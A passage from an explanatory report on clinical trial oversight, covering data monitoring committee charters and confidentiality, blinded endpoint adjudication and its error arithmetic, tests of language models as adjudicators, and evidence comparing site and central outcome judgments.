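Members told CTTI that they had not felt pressure from sponsors to make a particular decision, and that any pressure they did feel came from other members. They also said that sponsors accept their recommendations. This is mildly reassuring, but people who had fallen out with a sponsor may not have been on CTTI's mailing lists, and members who had grown too close to a sponsor may not have realized it.

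The survey also asked what members' contracts typically contain.

| Contract covers | Organisers | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 94% | 95% |
| Conflicts of interest | 79% | 88% |
| Independence from the sponsor | 70% | 66% |
| Indemnity | 58% | 63% |
| Pay for unscheduled meetings | 67% | 46% |
| Pay for work outside regular meetings | 61% | 43% |
| Reporting under the Sunshine Act | 55% | 21% |

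Nearly every contract protects the sponsor's secrets, but about a third don't mention the committee's independence. Organisers and members also give different accounts of pay for unscheduled meetings, which a committee calls when it is worried. Some of the difference may be chance, because the two groups were describing different trials, and some members may not have read their contracts closely.

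The US Sunshine Act requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes the reports. In principle, anyone could use them to look up the ties between a sponsor and an American doctor on a trial's committee, but only if the trial names the committee's members.

These percentages don't show how much members earn. According to Grant and colleagues, there is broad agreement in the literature that companies should pay the usual professional rates, and that committee fees should not be a member's main income. Some writers want the money to go to the member's employer. These are opinions about how much money is harmless. The committee fee is also not the only payment to watch, since VIGOR's chair had a separate consulting contract.

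DAMOCLES asked about conflicts of interest in two surveys. The first sampled 45 trials published in 2000 and obtained information on 31. Seven of those had formal committees, and only four gave full details. The second sampled 40 ongoing trials, mostly British and publicly funded, and obtained at least partial information on 36. Twenty had committees, but only one reported a formal policy on conflicts of interest. Members of two committees were not independent. On one of these, at a drug company, the members were employees who worked on other projects and had to keep the interim results from their colleagues.

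Both surveys are more than twenty years old and provide little information about company trials. Several investigators referred the researchers to the company paying for their trial, but the companies mostly refused to help, or agreed and then sent nothing.

### Thirteen charters

DAMOCLES also published a model charter in 2005. It covers the committee's duties, membership and meetings, who sees which data, how the members reach decisions, and what happens after the trial. In *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (2025), Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues compared real charters with the model.

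The charters were difficult to obtain. The researchers requested them from 18 COVID-19 trials published in leading journals and received four. They identified nine more infectious disease trials through the US registry, and one investigator sent a charter. They found three more in court records, all from company cancer trials, and five in supplements to published papers. The final sample had eight charters from public sponsors and five from companies.

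| Provision | Charters out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Interim data and deliberations are confidential | 13 |
| Protection against members' conflicts of interest | 12 |
| Committee sees unblinded results as a matter of course | 10 |
| Ethics committees hear of recommendations | 4 |
| Sponsor or trial leaders must respond by a deadline | 3 |
| Regulators hear of recommendations | 2 |
| Procedure for disputes with the sponsor or trial leaders | 2 |
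| Indemnity for members | 1 |

The sample is too small and unusual for the exact numbers to matter much. The low figure for indemnity is probably misleading, because sponsors usually put indemnity in the contract, and around 60% of CTTI's respondents said theirs did. Rules on telling regulators or ethics committees may also appear in the trial protocol.

The charters still differ on important points. One company's charter for a breast cancer trial gave the committee only blinded data and did not state how it could ask for more. A malaria trial's charter had no conflict-of-interest rules and had the principal investigators prepare the statistical report. Only two charters had a procedure for disputes. The malaria charter called for an outside arbitrator. The other, for a dengue trial, allowed the committee to disband if it could not settle its differences with the trial's leaders, but barred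 members from publicly announcing what they had recommended or what the sponsor had decided.

### Why committees keep interim results secret

Grant and colleagues found almost complete agreement that interim results and committee discussions should be confidential. The usual reasons are that early estimates are unreliable and that seeing them changes how people behave.

One case study is a European breast cancer trial that began in 1979 without an independent committee. All patients received radiotherapy, and the investigators tested whether adding chemotherapy or hormones helped them live longer. The trial's own statistician looked at the results every six months and could share significant ones with the study coordinator and the main clinicians. By October 1983, after 62 deaths, the hazard ratio for death with chemotherapy was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.92), which suggested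 chemotherapy cut the death rate by almost half. In the final results, after 202 deaths, the ratio was 0.84 (0.64 to 1.12), and the data no longer ruled out chemotherapy having no effect on survival.

Recruitment also slowed, from about eight patients a month between March and October 1983 to about two a month in the winter of 1984–85. The organisers closed the trial in 1985 because so few patients were joining, although it had already passed its original target of 330. Recruitment can slow for many reasons, and Grant and colleagues chose this trial because it illustrates the danger. But a doctor who believed the early figures would understandably hesitate to let randomisation decide whether a patient got chemotherapy.

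In company trials, investors also want the numbers, and in LIGHT an early release moved the share price and ended the trial.

Even pooled results, which don't separate the trial's arms, can lead people to guess whether a drug works. Fleming and colleagues imagine a trial in advanced cancer in which doctors expect 15% of the control group to survive two years. If 25% of all patients survive that long, people will assume that the drug works, since with arms of equal size and 15% survival among the controls, survival on the drug would have to be 35%. The controls may have done better than expected, but the investigators could still act on the assumption. Fleming and colleagues would therefore show pooled results only to people who need them, for instance to check that the trial is large enough.

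Other specialists seem more willing to share pooled results. Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of two professional societies for trialists and biostatisticians. Among those who answered the question, 64% would share the combined event rate outside the monitoring committee, particularly with the steering committee, but 63% would not share the rate for the control arm alone. Only 12% of the roughly 3,100 people invited responded to the survey.

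### Whether participants are owed the data

Richard Lilford and colleagues are the best-known critics of this secrecy, and Grant and colleagues summarise their argument. Suppose a committee sees fairly convincing evidence that one treatment is better, but the result has not crossed its stopping boundary. Continuing the trial will give future patients a more precise answer, but half of the current patients will receive what looks like the worse treatment. The committee makes this choice for participants using private rules of thumb, and people deciding whether to join never learn that there was a choice to make. If another trial had already published the same results, doctors would have a duty to tell these people about them. Lilford and colleagues call the practice "at best paternalistic, at worst authoritarian and arguably unnecessary".

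Lilford and colleagues call secrecy about interim results unnecessary because they doubt that openness would ruin recruitment. Doctors start with different opinions, so interim results that favour a new treatment may persuade its supporters to stop randomising patients, but may also persuade sceptics that the question is open and bring them into the trial. The Growth Restriction Intervention Trial, which studied when to deliver babies who were growing poorly in the womb, released its interim results to the doctors recruiting for it, and recruitment did not fall. The trial presented the results with Bayesian methods, which can combine new data with a cautious starting estimate so that a striking difference based on few events has less influence. Lilford and colleagues also think the press overreacts to interim results partly because secrecy has left people with so little experience of them.

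A defender of secrecy can reply that published results are usually complete and checked, whereas interim results may omit deaths that hospitals have yet to report, as happened in CAST. Secrecy also doesn't leave patients unprotected, because the committee monitors the trial on their behalf and can warn them of a specific danger without releasing everything. The WHI's committee had participants told about heart attacks and blood clots. In DAMOCLES's survey of completed trials, one of the seven committees advised that new patients be told of an increased risk before joining.

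The case for secrecy is much stronger for company trials. Doctors saw the results of the growth restriction trial, but this is little evidence of what happens when investors and competitors see them too. The trial is a better guide for publicly funded trials of treatments already in use, where doctors disagree strongly and the results don't affect a share price. Even for those trials, one success and one apparent failure are not enough to settle the question.

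Part of Lilford's objection still applies to every kind of trial. Participants cannot agree to wait for the results unless they know that someone may already have seen a difference between the arms. A consent form could explain this without revealing any data.

### Opening the records afterwards

Another complaint is that secrecy leaves committees answerable to almost nobody. At CTTI's 2015 meeting, some participants worried that regulators would never find out if a sponsor rejected a committee's advice. Others replied that if committees could go straight to regulators, they might do so before the sponsor had a chance to respond. Participants also noted that the public can learn little about how committees work, probably because confidentiality continues after a trial closes.

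Once a trial ends, the main reasons for secrecy have mostly gone. Recruitment is over, and after the final results are published, the interim ones can no longer mislead investors about the outcome. CTTI recommends that the committee's minutes and reports go to the sponsor and regulators at the end of the trial "as needed", and that the charter set out what members may disclose. This lets regulators check a committee's work, but patients, other doctors and researchers get nothing that would show them whether committees do their job.

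Charters are the easiest documents to release because they contain no results. Eckstein and colleagues suggest requiring or rewarding public access to them, which would help researchers study how committees work. They cite papers from 2023 and 2024 that argue for public charters, including work by DeMets and Fleming, who both firmly defend keeping interim data secret. A sponsor might object to publishing the stopping boundaries during a trial, because an outsider who knew them could infer something about the interim results each time the committee recommended continuing. The sponsor could withhold the boundaries until the trial ends. Grant and colleagues also recommend that a trial's final report name the committee's members and describe how the monitoring worked.

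Minutes are harder to publish, because members may speak less freely if they expect strangers to read their words, and a frank remark about an early death could end up in a lawsuit. Calis and colleagues suggest that when a committee disagrees, its formal statement can describe the different opinions without saying who held them. Published minutes could do the same. One participant at the CTTI meeting had obtained a sponsor's permission to publish an account of a committee's work after the trial closed, and others suggested putting such an agreement in the charter. That seems better than asking afterwards, when a sponsor with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

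Fleming and colleagues propose a mediator for cases where a committee thinks the sponsor is misleading the public now and publication years later would come too late. The mediator would hear both sides and give an opinion. This has an advantage over simply freeing members to speak, because the mediator may find that the committee is overreacting, and the sponsor can make its case before its reputation is damaged.

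But a mediator's opinion does not release committee members from their confidentiality agreements, so they would still be bound by them if the sponsor ignored it. The charter would have to say in advance that the mediator could publish the opinion, or at least send it to the regulator, and set a deadline for the mediation. AstraZeneca's monitoring board made its objection public in less than a day, whereas a mediation that took months could leave doctors prescribing a drug based on a claim the committee knew was doubtful.

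## How blinded adjudication works and which errors it can correct

Adjudication committees, which decide whether each reported event counts as an endpoint, follow custom more than rules. The international guideline gives them one short paragraph of their own, and *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?* (Held, 2018) states that there is no scientific evidence on how to run the review.

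### From chest pain to verdict

The charter should define a heart attack and list the documents needed to confirm one before the 68-year-old woman in the diabetes trial arrives at hospital with chest pain. Definitions of bleeding used to vary so much that, according to Held, a single trial often applied several. An expert group led by the FDA has since published definitions of the main cardiovascular events, which are becoming standard.

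Something trialists call a trigger then has to bring her case to the committee. The simplest trigger is a report from the site investigator that she may have had a heart attack. Staff can also search the trial's database for signs of unreported events, such as a raised blood marker, a new heart medicine or the words "chest pain" in a list of side effects.

An office then assembles her file and asks the hospital for anything missing. In an open-label trial, the staff also remove anything that would reveal her treatment. *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials* (Seltzer and colleagues) advises doing all this during the trial, because a hospital may be unable to find a missing document months or years later.

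Two doctors usually review the file separately. If they agree, their verdict is final. Trials differ in how they settle disagreements. *Rationale and design of 'discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults'*, the plan for a Swiss, Dutch and French trial, has one reviewer write out the reasons for a verdict and the other consider them. If they still disagree, a third reviewer decides without knowing what the first two thought. *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, the protocol for an open-label trial, has two reviewers discuss each case and take it to the chair if they can't agree. Discussion is probably quicker, but one confident reviewer can sway the other.

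At the end, the data staff lock the committee's database so that nobody can change a verdict. *Comparison of Investigator-Reported and Clinical Event Committee–Adjudicated Outcome Events in GLASSY* (Leonardi, 2021) describes a committee whose verdicts were locked before the main trial ended, so nobody could revise them in light of the final results.

### Who picks the judges

The sponsor sets up the committee, signs an agreement with it before work begins and normally pays for it, often through a research centre or company that runs adjudication as a service. Seltzer and colleagues accept that sponsors will have a say in which events the committee reviews and how it defines them. Once the charter is signed, they want the members and the organisation handling the files to be completely independent of the sponsor. For early trials, they would let a single doctor from the sponsor adjudicate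 the events.

At a 2021 workshop, Bram Zuckerman of the FDA described independent adjudicators as qualified experts with no conflicts of interest, free of inappropriate influence from sponsors and investigators, according to DCRI's *Clinical Endpoint Classification and Adjudication* (2021). The international standard, in the European Medicines Agency's text, specifies only "managed conflicts of interest". Much of the practical advice comes from people with a stake in adjudication services. Seltzer worked for and owned shares in a company that specialises in adjudication, and Held chairs the adjudication committee at a Swedish centre that offers the service to drug companies.

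### Errors that fall equally on both arms

A committee can miss real events or count events that didn't happen. Its sensitivity is the share of real events that it counts, and its specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves out. Suppose a trial has 5,000 patients in each arm, and the true risk of a heart attack is 10% in the control arm and 8% in the drug arm. The committee judges outcomes with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity in both arms.

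| | Control | Drug | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real heart attacks | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| Real heart attacks counted | 450 | 360 | 0.80 |
| Non-events counted by mistake | 90 | 92 | 1.02 |
| Total counted | 540 | 452 | 0.84 |

The trial therefore observes risks of 10.8% and 9.0%, and a fifth of the drug's benefit, measured as a reduction in relative risk, has disappeared. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, give the general rule for the gap between the two risks:

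observed difference = true difference × (1 − φ − θ)

Here φ is the false-positive rate (2% in the example) and θ is the false-negative rate (10%), so the true gap of 2 percentage points shrinks to 1.76. The rule holds when both rates are the same in each arm, as they generally will be when the judges are blinded. Errors then cannot create an effect where none exists, because they only multiply the true gap, which is zero.

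The table also shows that the two kinds of error affect a ratio differently. Missing a tenth of the real heart attacks in both arms left the ratio at 0.80. The false heart attacks moved it closer to 1 because they were split almost evenly between the arms.

Dilution hurts a sponsor trying to prove a benefit, but it can help the sponsor in a safety trial. If the 10% risk were on the drug and the 8% on placebo, the true risk ratio would be 1.25 and the observed one 1.19, so the drug would look safer than it is. Blinding the adjudicators does not prevent these errors, and a sponsor that helps write the endpoint definitions can make them more or less common without knowing which patients received the drug.

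### How many readers, and where

Adding readers can reduce these errors. If each reader wrongly counts 10% of non-events as events, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will wrongly count only 2.8%. But if all three make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10%.

Kahan and colleagues simulated trials of 1,000 patients with true risks of 50% and 41.2% in the two arms. These trials would detect the difference 80% of the time if every outcome were judged correctly. With a single reader who misjudged 20% of patients who had an event and 20% of those who did not, the trials detected it about 40% of the time. Using three readers raised this to 56% when their verdicts were weakly correlated, but made almost no difference when the correlation was 0.9. Going from five readers to seven added less than 4 percentage points even when the correlation was weak. Since published correlations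 are often above 0.5, Kahan and colleagues see little reason to use more than three readers.

One recommendation is to have outcomes judged by whoever makes fewer mistakes, whether doctors at the hospital or readers at a central office. Central readers are easier to train consistently, while site doctors know the patient, though that knowledge can mislead them. In trials of bowel disease, site and central readers disagreed about endoscopy videos in up to 30% of cases. This was mainly because site doctors rated the disease as more severe, perhaps knowing that the patient felt ill.

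When nobody knows whether site or central readers are more accurate, Kahan and colleagues suggest a vote among one site reader and two central readers, which did well across their simulations. This advice assumes that the site reader is blinded too. In an open-label trial, one of the three voters would know the treatment.

### Events the committee never receives

Now suppose the trial is open-label and the drug does nothing. The true risk is 10% in both arms, so each has 500 heart attacks. Many of the doctors believe the drug protects the heart, so they are slightly quicker to attribute a doubtful chest pain to indigestion when the patient is taking the drug. The doctors refer 90% of the heart attacks in the control arm and 80% of those in the drug arm.

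The committee receives reports of 450 real heart attacks from one arm and 400 from the other. Even if it is perfectly blinded and never makes a mistake, it will confirm them all, a ratio of 0.89. By the square-root approximation, z is 1.7, which is not statistically significant. A trial twice the size would give a z of about 2.4 and seem to prove that a useless drug prevents heart attacks. The same referral pattern could also make a harmful drug look harmless. If the drug raised the true risk from 10% to 11.25%, the sites would refer 9% of patients in each arm.

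A blinded committee cannot correct this, because the missing heart attacks are not in the files it receives. Blinding helps protect the committee's judgments from bias, but it does not protect the selection of cases referred to it. Many open-label trials nevertheless rely on unblinded investigators to identify cases. In *STOP-or-NOT*, a French trial of whether patients should stop certain blood-pressure drugs before surgery, doctors who know the treatment diagnose the complications, and a blinded committee reviews them (*Impact of renin-angiotensin system inhibitors continuation versus discontinuation* is the trial's protocol). The international guideline also describes the committee's task as reviewing endpoints that investigators have reported. Referral was later part of the dispute over RECORD, an open-label trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone.

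### Looking for the missing events

One remedy is to search for events without waiting for a doctor to report them. GLOBAL LEADERS was an open-label trial of anti-clotting drugs after stenting that originally relied on investigators' reports. For 7,585 of its patients, the GLASSY team searched the trial's forms for signs of unreported events. A cardiologist removed the obvious false alarms and sent the rest to a blinded committee. Leonardi reports that the committee confirmed 377 of the 432 unreported cases it could judge (87%), almost the same share as for the cases that sites had reported. These 377 events, over two thirds of them bleeds, made up 18% of all confirmed events.

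So the 20 hospitals that had recruited the most patients had missed nearly one event in five. The drugs' estimated effects pointed in the same direction with or without the committee, which suggests that the hospitals had not missed very different shares of events in the two arms. But the search could find only events that had left traces in forms the hospitals themselves had filled in. Partly for this reason, ATTACK plans to cross-check several sources of data. Public health registers are one possible source, although Held warns that their diagnostic codes are crude, depend on the local doctor's judgment and may miss bleeds.

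Another remedy is for the committee to review some of the cases in which the site reported no event. Seltzer and colleagues suggest doing this when the database contains symptoms or blood results typical of a heart attack but the site didn't report one. The committee could read perhaps the first 50 such cases and, if it finds few missed heart attacks, a tenth of the rest. Kahan and colleagues advise against sending central readers only the suspected events. They think it is inconsistent to trust site doctors when they report no event but not when they report one. If a site misses 10% of real events and the committee then misses 5% of those it receives, the trial misses 14.5% of real events in total. Where sites do the first sorting, Kahan and colleagues want them to pass on every case in which they can't definitely rule out an event.

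Their objection is weaker for the many heart trials that report a ratio. Double screening also removes most false positives, the errors that distort a ratio when error rates are the same in both arms. Suppose the true risks are 10% and 8%, a ratio of 0.80, and that the sites also wrongly count 10% of non-events and the committee 5%. Double screening would then give a ratio of 0.81, while a committee that read every file would give 0.87. Referral by sites is therefore a reasonable way to save work in a well-blinded trial. In an open-label trial, nobody can assume that the sites miss the same share of events in each arm, so searching for missed events is worth much more.

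### Real events with thin files

A committee can also lose real events by insisting on documents. GLASSY's committee counted every death, even if nothing was known about it, but would not judge any other event from a form's description alone. It set aside 31 of 405 possible heart attacks, mostly because nobody had sent the blood-marker results. In an open-label trial, this can also make errors unequal between treatment groups, because a doctor who trusts the drug may not order the blood test, and the committee will then reject a real heart attack for lack of proof.

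Committees do seem to reject some real events. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* found that patients whose reported hospital stays for heart failure were rejected by committees were about as likely to die later as those whose stays were confirmed. Some of the patients with rejected stays may have been seriously ill with something else, but they would probably have been healthier as a group if the committees had mostly been removing false alarms.

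At the 2021 workshop, the cardiologist Chris O'Connor argued that this strictness has kept trials from showing positive results. In CHARM-Preserved, he said, counting the investigators' events would probably have led to approval of candesartan for one type of heart failure. In PARAGON-HF, adding the investigators' events to the confirmed ones made the drug's effect statistically significant. He added that committees don't have the information the doctor had at the bedside. Scott Solomon, arguing the other side, said that counting events no drug could have prevented makes a drug's effect harder to detect, and that investigators apply definitions inconsistently. The two trials were picked because the choice of which events to count mattered in them, so they can't show which problem is more common.

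The loss also matters for safety. In the original diabetes example, with 250 heart attacks in one arm and 200 in the other, the confidence interval began at 1.04. If a very strict committee confirmed only 60% in each arm, the counts would be 150 and 120. The ratio would still be 1.25, but the interval would run from 0.98 to 1.59, so the evidence of harm would no longer be conclusive.

### Language models as readers

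Reading files is slow and expensive, and since 2024 several teams have tested whether language models can do it. In *Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure*, Cunningham, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied a model developed in one health system to a trial at many hospitals. The model agreed with the committee on 87% of hospital stays, and on 93% after further training on the trial's own cases. They report that human reviewers agreed with each other on 94%, so the retrained model was close to the best that could be expected.

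General-purpose models did less well at first. *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, 2025) reports that GPT-4 matched the experts in 68% of cases when deciding whether deaths were cardiovascular. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-mini agreed with a committee on 86% of deaths, 84% of possible strokes and 76% of possible heart attacks in a trial of 5,661 patients. Both models are now well behind the best available, so these figures probably understate what current models could do.

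The most promising results come from dividing the work between AI and human adjudicators. Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication*, tested a purpose-built system on 13,885 suspected events. Alone, it recognised 86.4% of the endpoints that human adjudicators had confirmed, compared with 76.3% for GPT-4. When people judged the 30% of cases where its confidence was lowest, the figure rose to 95.6%. The trial's hazard ratio was 1.02 with human adjudication and 1.04 with the combined method.

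High agreement with human readers is not enough if a model's errors favor one arm, and few of these reports address that directly. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two arms. Its model agreed with human readers on 93.7% of answers drawn from phone calls with patients, and the rates in the two arms were nearly identical (93.4% and 93.9%). However, its accuracy seemed to depend on the arm for one of the five questions, whether the patient was taking medication. Three copies of one model would also be a poor substitute for three readers, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

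A model that reads only referred files will miss events that were never referred, just as a human committee does. But a model is cheap enough to run on every patient's records, including those of patients whose doctors reported nothing. Vemulapalli's system wrongly counted 0.6% of non-endpoints as endpoints. At that rate, reading the files of the 9,550 patients in the diabetes trial who had no heart attack would add about 57 false heart attacks, split evenly between the arms. Human readers could remove most of these by checking only the cases the model flagged.

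## Do central and local judgments give different results?

A trial with an adjudication committee usually has two judgments of each reported event, the site investigator's and the committee's. Researchers can calculate the treatment's effect from each set of judgments and compare the results, which on average hardly differ. But most of these comparisons come from trials in which the site investigators were blinded too. There is less evidence from open-label trials, and it is less consistent.

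### Two results from one trial

POINT, a double-blind trial at 269 sites, is a typical case. It gave aspirin plus either clopidogrel or a placebo to 4,881 patients who had just had a minor stroke or a brief stroke-like attack. The main endpoint was a new stroke, heart attack or death caused by a blocked blood vessel. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019) reports that the sites counted 129 patients with such an event on clopidogrel and 170 on placebo, while the adjudication committee counted 121 and 160. The hazard ratio was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.95) on the sites' count and 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) on the committee's. The sites and the committee disagreed about roughly one event in ten, but the corrections were split almost evenly between the two arms. They disagreed more often about major bleeding, where the hazard ratio fell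 from 2.58 to 2.32 after adjudication, but both figures show that clopidogrel caused more bleeding.

To combine many trials, reviewers divide the sites' result by the committee's for each trial. If the sites find a ratio of 0.76 and the committee finds 0.80, the result is 0.95. A value below 1 means the treatment looked better in the sites' judgments than in the committee's. Many reviews use odds ratios, which are close to hazard ratios when events are rare.

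The largest such review is *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 47 trials with 275,078 patients, all with outcomes that require some judgment, and found an average ratio of 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04). *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reports a ratio of 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10) for 14 trials whose main endpoint was stroke or included it.

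Heart failure is harder to judge because its symptoms overlap with those of other diseases. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* covers seven double-blind trials with 46,691 patients, all sponsored by Novartis. The committees confirmed between 88% and 99% of the cardiovascular deaths that sites reported, but only 62% to 88% of the hospital stays for heart failure. R², which measures how well the sites' hazard ratios predicted the committees' and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.80 for cardiovascular death (0.53 to 0.93) and 0.57 for hospital stays (0.10 to 0.83). The committees rejected so many hospital stays that their estimates for that outcome were less precise than the sites', though their estimates for cardiovascular death were usually slightly more precise.

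Those trials were blinded, whereas many cancer trials are open-label. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared the assessments of local doctors and central reviewers. For progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, the ratio of local to central hazard ratios averaged 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) in 92 trial reports. Where central reviewers found a hazard ratio of 0.80, local doctors would therefore typically have found 0.76. For the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, the ratio was 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09) in 74 reports. By contrast, *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* covers a double-blind trial of regorafenib for stomach and oesophageal cancer, in which the hazard ratio for progression was 0.39 from the sites and 0.40 after central review.

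### Assessors who know the treatment

A different kind of study found a much larger effect. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, by Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, collected 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor had judged the same outcome. On average, the odds ratio from the unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from the blinded assessors (0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%. Most of the trials tested surgery or another procedure, and the assessors judged outcomes such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was.

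The unblinded assessors were optimistic about patients in both groups, but more so about those who had received the new treatment. They counted 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treatment groups. In the median trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed the bias. The ratios in single trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so nobody can correct an unblinded trial by multiplying its result by a standard factor. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives a ratio of 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) from a similar study of outcomes measured as time to an event.

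Hróbjartsson was also the senior author of a later study, MetaBLIND, that did not find this bias. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) searched for meta-analyses that had pooled blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatment. They found 46, covering 397 trials, that could show how blinding the assessor affected a subjective outcome. The unblinded trials gave almost the same results as the blinded ones, with a ratio of 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), and the ratio was no lower for the more subjective outcomes.

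The result surprised the researchers, who still recommend blinding. A weakness of their method is that it compares different trials. Trials without blinding may also enrol a wider range of patients and do less to ensure they take the treatment, which would make the treatment look weaker and could cancel out an assessor's optimism. The interval also includes an average exaggeration of 14%. Comparing two assessors within one trial avoids most of these problems, so the 21 trials are better evidence that knowing the treatment can change a verdict, but weaker evidence of how often it does, because few trials use both kinds of assessor.

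Patients who know which treatment they are taking may also report side effects differently, and an adjudication committee can do little about a symptom that a patient never mentions. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports that odds ratios for side effects were about a third lower in trials whose participants knew what they were taking (ratio 0.68, interval 0.53 to 0.88).

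### Why these findings can all be true

The reviews mostly studied different arrangements. The table splits Cochrane's trials by what the site investigators knew and how cases reached the committee.

| Review | Trials | Local assessors | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 35 | Blinded | 1.00 (0.96–1.04) |
| Cochrane | 10 | Unblinded, and they identified the events for the committee | 1.11 (0.96–1.27) |
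| Cochrane | 2 | Unblinded, but the committee's events were identified independently | 0.76 (0.48–1.12) |
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | 21 | Unblinded, with a separate blinded assessor | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) |

In three quarters of the trials Cochrane reviewed, the site investigators were also blinded, so an adjudication committee could correct only random errors, which rarely change a result much.

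In ten more trials, the committee reviewed events that unblinded investigators had picked out. Close agreement in these trials is not very reassuring, because the committee never saw the cases that investigators had left out. Hróbjartsson and his coauthors deliberately excluded such trials. In the two trials where the committee's cases came from elsewhere, the sites' results were more favorable to the treatment, much as in the 21 trials. We would expect this pattern if knowing the treatment affects which events doctors report, but there are only two such trials, and the interval includes 1. Cochrane gives a P value of 0.03 for the difference between the three groups, while Godolphin and colleagues cite the same review for an association with blinding at 0.07. With either value, the evidence is only suggestive, and more trials are needed.

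The outcomes also differed in how subjective they were. A stroke usually leaves evidence on a brain scan, while two honest doctors can disagree about whether a wound has healed. Among the 21 trials, the ratio was 0.55 for the most subjective outcomes and 0.93 for the others, although that difference could be due to chance. Sponsors constantly have to judge how likely it is that a treatment caused a serious adverse event, and in one stroke trial, sites and adjudicators agreed on this only 54% of the time.

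Many trials collect both judgments but publish only one. Funada and colleagues identified 149 reports of trials in which both local doctors and central reviewers had assessed progression, but only 92 gave both results. They sent 121 emails asking for missing details and got 15 replies, only one of which had enough information to use. Companies funded 93% of the trials in the analysis, and Funada and colleagues suspect that sponsors are less willing to publish when the two judgments conflict. If so, the real exaggeration in open-label cancer trials is larger than 5%.

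### What an average near 1 can hide

An average of 1.00 is possible even when individual trials show large differences, if those differences go in both directions. A follow-up of a New Zealand trial of steroids given before birth illustrates this, although it compared sources of data instead of sites with a committee. Shahbaz, Harding and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of utilizing either a self-reported questionnaire or administrative data*, calculated the relative risk of seven conditions from official health records and again from an expert panel's verdicts. The average difference was only 0.06. But for diabetes, steroids seemed to raise the risk according to the records (relative risk 1.10) and lower it according to the panel (0.74). Neither figure was statistically significant, and such swings are unsurprising with 424 participants.

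An average can also hide a few badly biased trials. If the sites in three of Cochrane's 47 trials had exaggerated the benefit by 30% and those in the other 44 had been perfectly accurate, the equally weighted average ratio would be 0.98, well inside the published interval. The review is therefore good evidence that bias at the sites is not widespread, but it can't rule out serious bias in the particular trial a regulator has to judge.

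Statistical tests for variation between trials are of limited help. The cancer review found no variation beyond chance, but its main calculation treated the two judgments of each patient as unrelated, an assumption the review calls implausible. That assumption overstates how much the two results would differ by chance, so it can hide real differences.

These comparisons also cannot reveal events that the sites never reported, because those events are usually missing from both counts. A second team can look for them by judging the trial again, as happened with RECORD, the rosiglitazone trial.

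### PARAGON-HF and PLATO

In one of the seven heart failure trials, the choice between the committee's count and the investigators' count affected the conclusion. PARAGON-HF compared sacubitril/valsartan with valsartan alone in 4,822 patients whose hearts still pumped fairly normally. The endpoint combined cardiovascular deaths with hospital stays for heart failure, including repeat stays. On the committee's count, the result was borderline, and the trial officially failed to show that the combination was better. The result passed the usual test of significance on the investigators' count, but the trial had not planned to rely on that analysis.

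The committee confirmed 69% of the hospital stays that investigators reported. According to *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, about 92% of the rejections were due to missing documents for the signs, symptoms or treatment that the definition required. Experts later reassessed the cases using looser criteria, based on how probable heart failure was, and the result was again nominally positive.

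Since both the investigators and the committee were blinded, neither count should have favored the drug unfairly. The committee probably did discard real events. But Novartis had an interest in the more favorable count, and it employs several of the analysis's authors. A sponsor that can choose between two counts after seeing both gets a second chance at success. If the z statistics from the two counts have a correlation of 0.9, a useless drug has about a 3.5% chance of passing at least one test, compared with 2.5% for a single test. The sponsor can avoid this modest increase by naming the main count in advance and publishing the other alongside it.

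PLATO was a double-blind comparison of two anti-clotting drugs, the sponsor's ticagrelor and clopidogrel. The count of heart attacks favored ticagrelor more after adjudication than in the sites' reports, which critics of the trial have found suspicious.

The direction of the change does not show why the result changed. A blinded committee can reveal more of a real benefit by finding missed heart attacks or removing false ones, and chance can put most of the corrections in one arm. A committee that had learned which treatment each patient received could produce the same totals. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need a list of every changed verdict by arm, a record of how each case reached the committee, and a check on whether the files revealed the treatment. It would also be inconsistent to distrust the committee in PLATO only because its count helped the sponsor, while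 trusting the investigators in PARAGON-HF, whose count also helped the sponsor.

### Is adjudication worth its cost?

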